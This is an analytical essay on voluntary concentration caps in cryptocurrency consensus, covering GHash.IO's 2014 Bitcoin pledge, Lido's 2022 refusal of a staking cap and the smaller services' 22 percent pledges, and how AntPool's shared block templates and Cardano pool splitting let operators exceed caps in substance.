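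It comes from a formula by Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, which extends the catch-up probability for an attacker with a fraction *q* of the hashrate. The attacker builds the secret chain while the merchant waits for *z* blocks, so the gap at the end of the wait is usually smaller than *z*. With *p* = 1 − *q*, the attacker has found *λ* = *zq*/*p* blocks on average by then. The actual number, *k*, varies around this average according to the Poisson distribution, and the attacker makes up the remaining *z* − *k* blocks with probability (*q*/*p*)^(*z* − *k*). The sum below is the attacker's chance of failing, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of success:

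*P* = 1 − Σ [ *λ*^*k* × e^(−*λ*) / *k*! ] × [ 1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z* − *k*) ], summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = *z*

With *q* = 0.4 and *z* = 6, *q*/*p* is two-thirds and *λ* is 4. An attacker with average luck is therefore two blocks behind when the goods arrive, and has a (2/3)² or 44 percent chance of catching up. Averaging over all possible starts, lucky and unlucky, raises the chance to 50.4 percent. Waiting for more blocks reduces the risk slowly. In Friedenbach's table, the attacker still has a 36 percent chance after ten blocks and 18 percent after nineteen, which take more than three hours to arrive.

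By the same formula, a miner with a third of the hashrate reverses a six-block payment about 22 percent of the time, and a miner with a quarter about 5 percent. The risk rises steadily, with no jump at 40 percent. A limit there kept GHash.IO from being certain to reverse a payment, but still allowed it up to about an even chance, which was too high to reassure a merchant.

The 25 percent limit that Hacking Distributed had proposed in June rests mainly on selfish mining, Eyal and Sirer's name for a strategy of hiding blocks. A pool that uses it keeps a new block secret and starts work on the next one. If it finds a second block before anyone else finds a first, it can wait until the others find a block and then publish both of its own, so that the network drops theirs. If the others find a block while the pool is only one ahead, the pool publishes its block at once, creating a tie that is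 settled by whoever finds the next block.

The pool sometimes loses its own block this way, but if it is large enough its rivals lose more. The network adjusts its difficulty so that blocks keep arriving about every ten minutes, so a pool that wastes enough of its rivals' work ends up with a larger share of the same income. How large it needs to be depends on *γ*, the fraction of the other miners who build on the pool's block in a tie. In Eyal and Sirer's model, selfish mining pays once the pool's share exceeds

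(1 − *γ*) / (3 − 2*γ*)

If nobody else builds on the pool's block, *γ* is 0 and the threshold is one-third. Bitcoin's software favoured whichever block arrived first, so a pool with very fast connections might push *γ* close to 1 and the threshold close to 0. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose between tied blocks at random, which would set *γ* at one-half and the threshold at 25 percent. They thought no fix was possible above one-third, and wanted protocol changes to deter larger pools, with social pressure as a stopgap.

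GHash.IO's limit was well above both thresholds. Eyal and Sirer's model implies that a pool with 40 percent of the hashrate would win about 48 percent of the blocks even if no other miner built on its block in a tie.

The case for a 25 percent limit is weaker in practice than in theory. Gordon Mohr, commenting on the Princeton post, pointed out that selfish mining would leave a visible trail of discarded blocks, and that nobody had seen one even when mining was highly concentrated. The post's author largely agreed, but worried about abuses that rely on private threats. A 25 percent limit is also hard to meet. It requires at least four pools, compared with three for a 40 percent limit, and Foundry USA's 27 percent share in October 2026 would exceed it.

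### How the pool shrank and closed

GHash.IO's share was already below 40 percent when the pool announced that limit. Matonis gave its share as 34.6 percent on 13 July, Pick as 33 percent on 17 July, and a poster on a cryptography mailing list as 32 percent on 20 July. Ben Laurie replied to that poster, in *What has Bitcoin achieved?* (2014), that the pool would now presumably wait to take over the currency until doing so was profitable enough.

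At the end of August, Discus Fish overtook GHash.IO. The mining statistician organofcorti noticed that GHash.IO had lost about 10 petahashes on 23 August, the same day an unknown miner started up with about the same amount, nearly 5 percent of the network (organofcorti, 2014, *August 31st 2014 Weekly Bitcoin Network*). A large customer may have left to mine alone, or GHash.IO's operator may have moved some of its own machines to an address without its name on it. Even if the operator did move them, adding 5 points to the pool's July share of about a third of the hashrate would not have taken it over 40 percent.

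In the same post, organofcorti called on Discus Fish to be as open about its data as GHash.IO now was, and to publish a plan for staying away from 51 percent. GHash.IO had hoped its rivals would make statements similar to its own, but of those at the round table, only Peernova had done so. Its president told CoinDesk that a pool it was still developing would keep to a similar cap. GHash.IO and Discus Fish, the two leading pools, stayed close for some weeks, and Discus Fish was ahead again in organofcorti's *September 21st 2014 Weekly Bitcoin*.

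GHash.IO declined more steeply as Bitcoin's price fell. Pick (2015) reported in *CEX.io Suspending Cloud Mining Service as Weak Bitcoin Prices Take Their Toll* that CEX.IO suspended cloud mining on 12 January 2015 because the service no longer covered its costs. By then GHash.IO had about 12 percent of the network, according to NewsBTC's *Weak Bitcoin Values Force CEX.IO Suspend Cloud Mining Services*. Its hashrate rose sharply for a week in September 2016, and organofcorti (2016) wondered in *September 18th 2016 Mining Pool* whether the pool was recovering, but it closed the next month.

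*October 23rd 2016 Mining Pool Statistics* (organofcorti, 2016) gives the best account of why miners left. Some moved when the pool went above 40 percent. Others left after CEX.IO's own mining became unprofitable and the pool shrank, because smaller pools pay less regularly. But organofcorti thought the largest loss of miners came from a security flaw in the connection between the pool and its members. Other pools had fixed the flaw, but GHash.IO took months to do so, even though outsiders had told the company that the pool's luck was improbably bad. As far as organofcorti knew, the company never compensated the miners who lost money.

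No share figure from after the pledge is above 35 percent. The figures are too scattered to rule out a brief rise above 40, but no report describes the pool nearing its limit or asking anyone to leave. The July cap was therefore never tested. GHash.IO might have kept it, but because of low prices and unhappy customers, it never had to turn miners away. Concentration in Bitcoin mining as a whole peaked around June 2014. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Romiti, Judmayer and colleagues, 2019) found further peaks in April 2016 and January 2018, by which time other pools had replaced GHash.IO.

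## Why did Ethereum's largest staking operator refuse a cap that smaller ones accepted?

GHash.IO was already below 39.99 percent when it announced that limit. Lido faced a harder request in 2022. It held 31 percent of all staked ether, according to CryptoSlate's *What Lido staking dominance may mean for Ethereum's future*, and several prominent Ethereum developers wanted a cap between 15 and 33 percent. Most caps in that range would have forced Lido to turn customers away immediately.

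### The vote of June 2022

Vasiliy Shapovalov, one of Lido's founders, opened the debate that May with a forum thread, *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?* Lido's share had roughly doubled in two months and briefly passed one-third. A contributor called Sacha wrote a long summary of both sides, modelled on the booklets that Swiss voters receive before a referendum. A Lido grant paid for the summary, but it presents the arguments for a cap fairly. Sacha also asked Ethereum researchers and the team at Rocket Pool, a rival, to comment on it.

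Voting began on 24 June on the question "Should Lido consider self-limiting?" According to The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2*, a yes would have committed Lido to slowing the inflow of ether, and a second vote would have decided how and by how much. Voters therefore rejected even the mildest possible limit. *Magnitude and direction of Lido attack vectors* (Neuder, 2023) gives the result as 99.81 percent against, on a turnout of about 8 percent. There are a billion LDO tokens, so the yes side had only about 150,000 of them, worth less than $200,000 at the price a month earlier.

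Only holders of Lido's token, LDO, could vote. The depositors whose ether Lido was staking had no say, and neither did the users of Ethereum, whom the cap was supposed to protect. When Lido created the token, it set aside almost 64 percent for investors, developers, founders, employees and validators, and kept the rest in the DAO's treasury. By May 2022 the 100 largest wallets held about 95 percent. As Stasavage argued about parliaments, a vote protects outsiders only if some voters share their interests, and most LDO holders stood to gain from Lido's growth. They may still have been right to reject the cap, but their near-unanimity is weak evidence that they were.

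### The case for a cap

Danny Ryan, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, made the fullest argument for limits in *The Risks of LSD* (2022). LSD stands for liquid staking derivatives, tokens such as Lido's stETH. Ryan thought any liquid staking service, regardless of its staff or code, would become dangerous if it passed a third, a half or two-thirds of all stake, because somebody has to decide who runs its validators.

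In Ryan's scenario, the LDO holders who govern Lido tell its operators to censor certain payments, or to work together to extract more MEV, the extra profit that validators can make by choosing and ordering the payments in a block. A group that controls several blocks in a row can extract more MEV. An operator that refuses loses its place at Lido. If the scheme pays well, ether staked through Lido earns more than ether staked elsewhere, so people stake more through Lido and operators find it harder to leave. A government that wanted censorship would also find it easier to pressure a few large LDO holders than thousands of validators around the world.

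Ryan did not think that replacing the token holders with an automatic rule would solve this. A service without managers would still need a formula for dropping bad operators. Income from MEV varies so much that the formula would have to compare operators, for example by dropping any whose income was more than 10 percent below the average. Suppose half of them adopt abusive methods that raise their income by 30 percent. The average rises by 15 percent, which leaves the honest operators 13 percent below it, so they are dropped.

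Ryan also appealed to depositors' self-interest. Ethereum's users could destroy a cartel's deposits by switching chains, so anyone who staked through an oversized service was putting their own ether at risk. He advised people to avoid any service with more than 25 percent of the stake. If depositors had heeded this warning, Lido would have had a commercial reason to stay small and would hardly have needed to promise anything. But Lido offered immediate convenience, and the danger was remote. In a summary, Sacha doubted that better education would change many minds.

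Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, suggested that a pool with more than 15 percent of the stake should keep raising its fee until enough customers left. This would have been gentler than turning new customers away, and it might not have cost Lido anything. Lido took 10 percent of staking rewards, and one member of Shapovalov's forum thread said 3 points of that went to the treasury. He calculated that if Lido's share fell from 30 to 15 percent, the treasury would need 6 points to earn the same amount, which would bring the total fee to 13 percent.

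A 13 percent fee probably would not have driven away half of Lido's customers. At a staking yield of 4 percent, it would have lowered a depositor's return from 3.6 to 3.48 percent. As Eridian later noted, Coinbase charged 25 percent and kept a fairly steady share of the market. Lido would therefore have needed a much higher fee to halve its share, and the higher fee might have left its treasury better off, so it is hard to explain the vote by fee income alone. Many people at the time believed that liquid staking would end up with one dominant token, because traders and lenders prefer the one that is easiest to sell. LDO holders who believed this had more to lose from giving up the lead than from forgoing a few years of fees.

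### Would the ether have gone somewhere worse?

Lido's core team said it had started the service to stop exchanges from winning the staking market. An exchange such as Coinbase holds its customers' coins, runs most of its own validators and must obey the government of the country it operates in. If Lido turned depositors away, its defenders argued, they would go to the exchanges, and Ethereum would end up more centralised than before. Alex Svanevik, a member of Lido's DAO and head of the analytics company Nansen, told Fortune that a more centralised or malicious rival, with no limit on its own growth, could race past Lido. (AI companies say much the same about less careful competitors.)

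The argument was strongest on who else could take the deposits. Rocket Pool was the obvious alternative, but it required operators to put up 16 of the 32 ether for each validator themselves, so it had plenty of depositors and too few operators. In May 2022 it had room for about 2,500 more ether, an amount Lido took in every three days.

Ryan Berckmans, who supported a cap, replied in the thread that the exchanges were not about to take Lido's place. Kraken had about a fifth of Lido's stake, and no exchange had a token that people used as widely as stETH. He proposed a two-year cap, which Lido could raise if an exchange started to catch up. Another participant, Izzy, asked why anyone should give such rivals the chance to catch up at all, since those with the largest economies of scale could grow fastest.

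Berckmans's answer deals with most of the displacement worry, but it weakens the promise, because the LDO holders who would have decided when an exchange was threatening enough to justify lifting the cap would also have profited from lifting it. They could have reduced this problem by fixing the condition in advance, for instance by having the cap lapse if any exchange passed 20 percent. Nobody seems to have put such a rule to a vote.

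Lido's defenders also objected to treating Lido as a single operator. More than 20 separate companies ran its validators, each with less than 2 percent of all staked ether. Shapovalov accepted that LDO holders might one day force these companies to act together, but he wanted to limit the holders' power rather than Lido's size. Adam Cochran, an investor, argued that supporters of a cap should name a specific attack and show that no change to Lido's code or rules could prevent it. Berckmans pointed to Ryan's coercion scenario, which he thought would remain possible as long as token holders chose the operators.

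Voters sided with Shapovalov by a wide margin. During the vote, The Block's *Lido community strongly against limiting its Ethereum staking dominance* reported that if the motion failed, Lido would look for other ways to reduce the risks of its position.

### The 22 percent pledges

During the 2022 debate, a pseudonymous Ethereum advocate, Superphiz, asked which staking service would be first to promise not to run more than 22 percent of validators. In August 2023, five smaller services (Rocket Pool, StakeWise, Stader, Diva and Puffer) pledged to stay below that figure.

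The 22 percent cap comes from the two-thirds threshold for finality. Three operators with 22 percent each have 66 percent, just short of 66.67, so they would need a fourth to reach it. An analyst named West gave Blockworks this explanation, though he thought that having to beg services to limit themselves showed a flaw in the network's design. The same arithmetic for other caps shows that whether a cap is low enough depends heavily on which danger it is meant to prevent.

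| If every operator stays at or below | Fewest operators that can block finality (over a third) | Fewest that can censor payments (over half) | Fewest that can finalise blocks alone (two-thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 22% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 15% | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A 22 percent cap offers no special protection against operators blocking finality, because two operators at the cap would hold 44 percent, more than the third needed to block it. To ensure that blocking takes at least three operators, the cap must be no higher than 16.7 percent, which is close to Buterin's 15. The effect of a cap also depends on what counts as one operator. The table counts each service as one, which is right for an exchange that runs its own validators, but Lido disputed that it should be counted this way.

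The pledges were also loose. *Accountability protocols?* (Nabben and De Filippi, 2024) reports that Rocket Pool's members voted for a limit, but gives the figure as 33 percent, not 22. Because no limit is written into code, members who vote for a cap can later repeal it, and they would be most likely to do so just as the service was approaching it.

None of the five was close to the limit. Rocket Pool, the second-largest liquid staking service of Lido's kind, had 182,192 ether in June 2022. Lido's 4.1 million ether was about 31 percent of all staked ether, so Rocket Pool had roughly 1.4 percent and would have had to multiply its share by 16 to reach 22 percent. Its number of validators was growing by 94 percent a year. At that pace, reaching the limit would have taken more than four years even if nobody else on the network had added any ether, and Rocket Pool's operators would have had to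 supply about 1.45 million ether of their own.

Four years later, the five pledgers were still far below the 22 percent cap. In mid-2026 each was smaller than Binance, the fourth-largest staker, which had 7.9 percent. Bloomingbit's *Lido V3* put Lido's share of liquid staking at 65 percent, down from 90, and Lido had about 24 percent of all staked ether in late 2025. On these figures, all other liquid staking tokens, including those from exchanges, came to about 13 percent, so the five pledgers combined would hardly have reached the cap that applied to each.

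Their promises therefore required no sacrifice, and may even have helped them, because small services could present themselves as more responsible than the market leader. Nabben and De Filippi quote Rocket Pool's commitment to "damage itself before endangering the stability of Ethereum", but Rocket Pool has never had to act on it. The pledges might still matter if a service approached 22 percent, because it could grow past that point only by publicly breaking its word, and competitors would be quick to point that out.

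Lido was the only one of these services that would have lost stake immediately under a cap. At the time of the vote, a 22 percent limit would have required it to give up 29 percent of its stake. By early 2024, when it had 9.2 million ether, staying at 22 percent would have left it with about 2.9 million less. Eridian calls its refusal "a data point of one", which is fair, and nobody can tell from it how Rocket Pool would have voted with a 31 percent share. But the pattern fits the Bitcoin case. GHash.IO and the five Ethereum services all accepted limits above their existing shares, while Lido refused a limit below its own.

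### How Lido shrank without a cap

Berckmans had expected that without a limit Lido's share of the stake would almost certainly grow to 35, 50 or even 85 percent. Instead it levelled off near 32 percent and then fell. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* reported a share of 25.7 percent in June 2025. The share was about 24 percent that December and 20.7 percent in June 2026, according to Four Pillars.

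Validators held 43.8 million ether at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). Counts of Lido's ether in June ranged from 8.6 to 9.1 million. If that had not changed by September, Lido's share was between 19.6 and 20.8 percent. So Lido has probably dropped below the 22 percent limit that its smaller rivals promised to respect, four years after refusing to consider one. If it had accepted that limit in 2022, it would have been over it until some time in the first half of 2026.

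Four Pillars attributes the fall to the growth of the whole staking market and stresses that Lido's ether more than doubled from 2022 to 2026. It did, but all of that increase came by early 2024, when Lido already had 9.2 million ether. For more than two years after that, Lido took in no more ether than it lost, while the market kept growing.

Much of the new ether came from institutions. Bloomingbit explains that many of them needed a validator operator in a particular country or with a particular certificate, which Lido's pooled system could not offer. Others wanted direct control or had no use for a tradable token. Critics of Lido's size may also have put off some depositors, but Eridian could not separate the effect of their campaign from ordinary competition. Users had been free to withdraw since 2023, but they did not leave en masse.

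These years are the closest thing to a test of the displacement argument, although Lido lost share to competition rather than a cap. Defenders of the argument can point out that much of the new stake went to large companies. Binance's staked ether rose by 335 percent over the period Bloomingbit studied, and Bitmine became the second-largest staker. Will Shannon, who works on Lido's node operator rules, says in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together have about 30 percent and are the ones to worry about. That figure looks a little high, because Lido's report puts Coinbase and Binance at 18.8 percent combined and ranks both above Kraken, so the three cannot have much more than 26 percent.

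No exchange has taken Lido's place. The largest has about half of Lido's share, which fits Berckmans's prediction that a capped Lido would at worst have to coexist with a strong competitor. Some decentralised services also grew quickly, with StakeWise up 328 percent. A cap in 2022 might have worked out worse than this, because the alternatives were so small then, or it might have helped them grow sooner. The exchange takeover that Lido's voters feared now looks less likely than they supposed, but most of the ether Lido doesn't get goes to companies rather than to people running validators at home.

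### What Lido limited instead

After refusing a size cap, Lido spread control of its stake among more operators. It had 29 at the time of the vote and about 700 by June 2026, according to Sandmark, but 34 professional operators still ran around 88 percent of the stake. Most of the others were individuals and small firms that had joined through the part of Lido open to anyone who posts a bond, and together they ran about 8.5 percent.

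Lido's DAO set numerical caps on parts of the protocol, but never on Lido as a whole. Lido (2025) reported that its two community programmes had reached their limits of 4 and 3 percent of the protocol's stake. The DAO presumably wanted to test newcomers before trusting them with more. When it introduced vaults, it also temporarily limited how much stETH people could create through them but, according to Goverland's summary of the proposal, not how much ether they could stake.

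The most important change was dual governance, which gives stETH holders a way to resist the LDO holders. Lido's developers first proposed it in 2022, during the debate over the cap. LDO holders approved it in June 2025 with 53.6 million tokens in favor, just over the 50 million needed for a quorum, and one voter opposed it with 1.18 tokens.

If LDO holders pass a change that would hurt depositors, it does not take effect immediately. Depositors who object can lock their stETH in a special account. According to Lido's guide, those who have already asked to withdraw can use their place in the queue for the same purpose. In the design that Nabben and De Filippi studied in 2024, objectors with 5 percent of all stETH could extend the delay, and those with 15 percent could freeze the decision. The two sides would then negotiate. If they failed to agree, the objectors could "rage quit" by taking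 their ether out of Lido together before the DAO could do anything else. A committee drawn from other Ethereum organisations would step in if the whole system locked up.

This is a real control limit, because LDO holders cannot quickly reverse it against the wishes of the people it protects. But there have to be many objectors. At the valuation Neuder used in October 2023, all stETH was worth about $15 billion, so 15 percent was worth $2.25 billion. Enough LDO to meet the quorum had cost only about $60 million in 2022. Objectors do not spend their tokens, but thousands of depositors who chose Lido to avoid thinking about validators would have to notice the danger and act within weeks.

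Nabben and De Filippi found other weaknesses in the design. Competitors could buy stETH and use it to obstruct Lido, for example by delaying the arrival of new operators. More seriously, people who use Ethereum without staking anything get no vote. Ryan had made this objection in 2022, before the developers finished the proposal. If a government ordered Lido to censor some payments, depositors might well prefer to comply and keep earning, in which case their veto would not help the people whose payments were blocked. BeInCrypto also reported that Lido had disclosed a technical flaw in the exit mechanism, though no users lost money.

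Vaults, which opened to stakers in January 2026, go further. Pshenichnyy and colleagues designed them so that owners can leave Lido's governance altogether in an emergency, such as a hostile takeover of the DAO. The terms for creating stETH get worse as one operator holds more ether, which gives large stakers a reason to spread theirs across several operators. This resembles the rising fee Buterin wanted, but it applies to operators within Lido and does not limit Lido's own size. Few people had used the vaults by June, which Shannon blamed on the long queue for new validators.

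Shapovalov thinks these measures hurt Lido's growth. He told DL News that its developers had worked on projects that bring little growth in the short or medium term, such as dual governance and community staking. The company behind the protocol had recently laid off 15 percent of its staff. He may have been looking for a flattering explanation of a bad year, since Lido was also losing institutional customers for unrelated reasons. Even so, LDO holders, who had refused to give up market share, approved a measure that reduced their own power and offered them no obvious income.

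### Does spreading control make size safe?

Buterin praised this approach in *Balance of Power*, his essay of 30 December 2025, which covers much more than staking. He fears large companies, large governments and large mobs, and thinks all three are getting stronger together. An organisation with twice its rival's resources this year may have 2.02 times as much next year, because size makes further growth easier, and if nothing interferes it ends up controlling everything. Large organisations used to be slow and clumsy, and their ideas leaked to competitors. Automation now helps the leaders act quickly with few staff, and they can sell products that nobody else can inspect or change.

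He wants societies to push back by spreading technology and control more widely. He suggests that anyone building something powerful should aim to have influence and help others gain it, without dominating them. He says every project needs a plan for avoiding concentrated power as well as one for making money.

Lido is his example of a project that has one. It managed about 24 percent of staked ether, yet people worried about it far less than they would about any other entity with that much. He attributes this to its dozens of operators and the veto that depositors now have. He adds that Lido should still never control all of the stake, and that it was far from the point where its size would become a danger, though he does not say where that point is. In 2022 he wanted pools with more than 15 percent of the stake to raise their fees, so he seems to have become more relaxed about size, or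 at least about Lido's.

The argument has to rest on what dispersal prevents, because people's worry doesn't measure how much danger they are in. Dispersal protects well against a single rogue operator. Lido's 34 professional operators each have about half a percent of all staked ether on average, while Coinbase has about 20 times as much under one management. A court order, a hack or a bad decision at one of Lido's operators would barely affect the network.

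Having many operators helps less if LDO holders give them all the same order. The operators can refuse, because they hold the keys that sign blocks, and the DAO would need months to replace them because validators have to queue to leave and enter. Hasu, an adviser to Lido, argued in 2022 that this made a sudden coup impossible and that the greater risk was a slow decline in the quality of the operators. But an operator would hesitate to defy LDO holders, who could eventually remove it and end its income from Lido. Neuder, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, calculated in 2023 that a typical operator managed 320,000 ether. With a yield of 4 percent and a 5 percent cut of the rewards, it earned 640 ether a year, or about $1 million.

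Having many operators does not protect against a fault in the contracts they all use, and it does little to limit influence exercised without orders. Neuder scored the severity of each danger out of ten, and admitted that the scores were subjective. He gave 4.7 to forced censorship, 5.1 to theft of depositors' ether by LDO holders, and his highest score, 6.3, to what he called soft power. Some of the teams that write Ethereum's software also run validators for Lido and depend on the income, so they might hesitate to support a change that would hurt it. Their silence would not trigger any veto. Critics interviewed for Blockworks' *Did Lido fly too close to the sun?* raised similar worries about influence over Ethereum.

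Neuder thought Lido's team was serious about decentralisation, and that it was wrong to call the protocol an attack on Ethereum merely because it was near one-third of the stake. Most of the attacks he examined would have ruined the attackers along with everyone else in Lido. But he worried about what might happen if Lido held a majority for five years. Depositors would be used to it by then and might not bother to leave when LDO holders began to use their position, so a veto that relies on alert depositors would be much weaker even if its code hadn't changed.

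Lido's decline has left this question open. With about a fifth of the stake, its operators could not block finality even if they all took part. Shannon told Sandmark that Lido would not be very dangerous above one-third either, since the worst outcome would be a temporary loss of finality that mostly hurt its own depositors and operators. That may be right about one-third, but a group of operators with more than half the stake can censor payments for as long as it likes, and its depositors might keep earning rewards while it did so.

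## How can an operator keep to a cap on paper and exceed it in fact?

Outsiders check a size cap by counting something, such as the blocks that carry one pool's name or the coins staked through one service. An operator can stay below the cap while gaining power that the count leaves out. The best evidence of how this happens comes from Bitcoin and Cardano, a smaller blockchain with a size cap built into its software. Most of the operators involved had never promised to stay small, but an operator that had promised could use the same methods.

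### Several pool names, one source of blocks

The tag a pool puts in its blocks only shows which pool a miner joined. Somebody else may have built the block template and chosen the payments in it.

The first clues came when several pools merged their block rewards in single transactions, as TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2023) reported. Whoever spends coins from several addresses at once usually holds the keys to all of them, so one party probably controlled all the pools' rewards. TheEnergyMag suspected AntPool or another company tied to Bitmain, which makes mining machines and owns AntPool, but could not identify the party. In December 2023 AntPool mined 26.6 percent of blocks under its own name, and the other pools in the group mined about 12 percent.

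No BS Bitcoin's *AntPool & Bitmain Acting as 'a Pool of Pools'* quotes the developer 0xB10C, who had heard speculation that Bitmain insured smaller pools against bad luck if they used its templates and sent it the block rewards. Smaller pools had an ordinary commercial reason for such a deal, since they may lack the capital to keep paying members through unlucky weeks. If the speculation is right, AntPool gained influence over other pools' blocks without necessarily trying to hide its size.

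To find out who built the templates, 0xB10C (2024), in *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools*, compared the jobs that pools send to their members. A job summarises a block's payments in hashes called Merkle branches, rather than listing each one. The first branch covers one payment, the second two, the third four, and the eighth 128. If all the branches in two jobs match, both templates contain the same payments in the same order.

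The later branches cover far more payments, so 0xB10C gave them more weight. In a job with *l* branches, a match at position *i* adds (1/2)^(1 + *l* − *i*) to the score. A match in the last branch adds a half, a match in the one before it adds a quarter, and so on. Two jobs that match only in the first seven of ten branches score about 12.5 percent.

0xB10C collected 690,000 jobs between June and September 2024. AntPool's jobs had an average similarity of 99 percent with Poolin's and 98 percent with BTC.com's. By comparison, two template sources that seemed to run ordinary, unconnected copies of Bitcoin Core scored 1 percent. Braiins, another pool, scored 32 percent with AntPool, perhaps because the two used separate but directly linked nodes.

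A shared mistake later strengthened the case. In March 2025, AntPool, Poolin and three other pools sent out jobs for blocks that would have created more coins than Bitcoin's rules allow. In *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks*, 0xB10C attributed the error to a probable bug in AntPool's code. Independent pools choose from much the same waiting payments, so their templates overlap a little, but such pools are unlikely to make the same odd error at the same time.

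AntPool's size depends on which of these links count:

| What counts as AntPool | Share of blocks in the month to mid-September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Blocks with AntPool's tag | 24.8% |
| AntPool, BTC.com and Poolin, whose templates were almost always identical | 26.0% |
| All nine pools with some link between their templates | 37.6% |

AntPool would have met a 25 percent cap under its own name but exceeded it when combined with its two closest partners. In a later estimate, 0xB10C put the wider group at about 40 percent of the hashrate in 2023 and the first half of 2024, close to the limit GHash.IO had set. But the group's membership is an assumption. 0xB10C counted SpiderPool among the nine linked pools in 2024, then left it out in 2025 for lack of evidence.

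The shared templates are well documented, while common control of the whole group is only suspected. Some of the smaller pools seem to have had a choice of template source. BTC.com used another source for about a day in June 2024, and Binance Pool switched from SpiderPool's templates to AntPool's that August. Customers of a template service might behave like this, but a single owner could also have switched the pools' suppliers.

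The links between these pools may also be looser than the word "group" suggests. In August 2026 SpiderPool mined two competing blocks at the same height, and AntPool's associates did not all build on the same one. In *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, 0xB10C (2026) suspected that Poolin's jobs came from a different node than AntPool's, probably one connected to AntPool's.

The AntPool case shows how easily a pool could get around a cap, though AntPool is not known to have promised one. Many of the smaller pools kept their own tags and payout addresses, and mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* points out that nobody could discover the arrangement with AntPool from those. If AntPool left a payment out of its templates, the payment would also be missing from its partners' blocks, but a count of tags would still show several pools.

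### One operator, many pools

Cardano uses proof of stake, as Ethereum does. Owners of its coin, ada, can assign their coins to a stake pool, which produces blocks and shares the rewards. The software sets a target number of pools, *k*, which is now 500. Each pool can earn rewards on at most 1/*k* of the ada in circulation, which is currently about 77 million of about 38.5 billion.

Input Output's *Staking parameters and network optimization* calls this a "soft cap", because a pool can accept ada beyond the cap but earns nothing extra for it. A pool with 154 million ada would earn about as much as one with 77 million, so each coin would earn about half as much. This gives its customers a good reason to leave, so nobody has to rely on the operator's promise to turn them away.

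The operator can keep its customers by opening a second pool. Registration requires a refundable deposit of about 500 ada, or $125 at 25 cents per ada. If half the customers move to the new pool, both pools are exactly full and everyone earns the normal return. The University of Edinburgh's *Pool splitting behaviour and equilibrium properties in Cardano rewards scheme* (2022) explains that Cardano's designers tried to discourage splitting with a bonus for operators who pledge their own ada to a pool. An operator that spread its ada across several pools was supposed to lose some of the bonus.

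In practice an operator with enough customers loses nothing. Let *ν* be a pool's stake as a fraction of the limit, and *π* the fraction of that stake that the operator has pledged. The bonus is proportional to

*ν*² × *π* × [ 1 − *π*(1 − *ν*) ]

For a full pool, *ν* is 1 and the expression reduces to *π*. Suppose an operator has 7.7 million ada of its own and enough customers to fill two pools. If it pledges everything to one pool, the bonuses are proportional to 0.1 and 0. If it splits the pledge equally, both are proportional to 0.05. The total bonus is the same either way, and the operator earns the basic reward twice. The bonus discourages splitting only when the operator can't fill the extra pool. With the same pledge but only 77 million ada in total, two half-full pools would earn less than half the bonus of one full pool.

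Most operators ignore the bonus anyway. Henin (2026) calculated in *Where stake concentrates across the pool population* that pledged ada earns a bonus of at most 0.68 percent a year, while anyone can earn about 2.3 percent by assigning ada to a pool without pledging it. About 96 percent of the money set aside for the bonus goes unclaimed.

Henin grouped Cardano's pools by operator, using their names, published descriptions and shared servers. In April 2026, 83 operators ran 449 of the pools large enough to produce blocks regularly, and those 449 pools held 76.7 percent of the ada in all such pools. The five largest operators, which included Coinbase and Binance, had a total of 5.44 billion ada, an average of 14 times the single-pool limit per operator.

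Operators here have clearly got round the cap without breaking any rule. An operator with 14 times the limit would lose about 93 percent of its rewards if it ran a single pool, so the cap must be a large part of why it runs many. But 35 of Henin's 83 operators had less than one pool's limit in total, so the cap can't be why they split. They may have wanted more fees, because each pool can charge its customers a fixed minimum of 170 ada every five days.

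The cap may still have slowed the largest operators. Cardano's top five have about 26 percent of the productive stake, slightly less than Foundry USA alone has of Bitcoin's hashrate. When a pool fills up, some customers have to pick another, and they may pick a rival's. This doesn't happen at an exchange, which chooses pools for its customers. Meanwhile, single-pool operators' share of all staked ada fell from 28 to 25 percent in roughly half a year.

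A proposed change, CIP-0050, would remove the gain from splitting into several pools. The present limit on each pool would remain, but a pool could also earn rewards on no more than 100 times the amount its operator had pledged to it. An operator with 1 million ada of its own could earn rewards on at most 100 million, whether it ran two pools or a hundred, because each new pool would take part of its pledge from the others.

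The change would have serious drawbacks. In a companion report, Henin (2026) estimated that it would cut the rewards on 84 percent of productive stake if operators kept their pledges as they were, and that the average return would fall from 2.27 to 0.44 percent. Exchanges would earn nothing, since they can't pledge their customers' coins. The proposal's supporters simulated a network with the rule and found about 160 independent operators, compared with 159 without it. An operator with 10 million ada to pledge could also earn rewards on a billion ada, so the rule would favour wealthy operators over popular ones with less to pledge.

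### Whose share should the cap limit?

Outsiders may know exactly how several businesses are connected and still disagree about which of them to count together. F2Pool's block rewards, for example, have gone into the same transactions as AntPool's, which suggests a shared custodian. But F2Pool runs its own nodes, and 0xB10C found no similarity between its templates and any other pool's. F2Pool had about 10 percent of the hashrate in April 2025, so counting it with the nine linked pools would bring their total close to half.

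Whether to add F2Pool's hashrate to the total depends on the danger the cap is meant to address. Someone worried about censorship should count templates, and by that measure F2Pool is independent. The custodian matters more to someone worried that a court might freeze miners' income, or that one bankruptcy might stop several pools from paying their members. A cap that mentions only "the pool's hashrate" doesn't specify which measure to use, and the operator will naturally prefer the one that makes it look small.

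A cap on staking could apply to a protocol, a company or whoever holds the keys. At Lido, for example, a cap on each company that runs validators would not limit the token holders who can give all of those companies instructions. If the cap applied to each protocol instead, one company could run validators for several protocols and stay within the cap at each.

Counting coins by owner would also understate an exchange's power. Henin found that exchanges and companies that stake for institutions hold 34.9 percent of Cardano's productive stake, almost none of it their own money. Thousands of customers own the coins on an exchange, but the exchange alone can decide how to use them to produce blocks.

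It is hard to call this circumvention, because none of it requires concealment and Lido had refused a cap anyway. The risk is that an operator accepts a cap in one unit and grows in another. A promise can reduce that risk by naming the act it is meant to prevent, such as leaving out payments, and then counting toward the cap everything the operator could use to do it.

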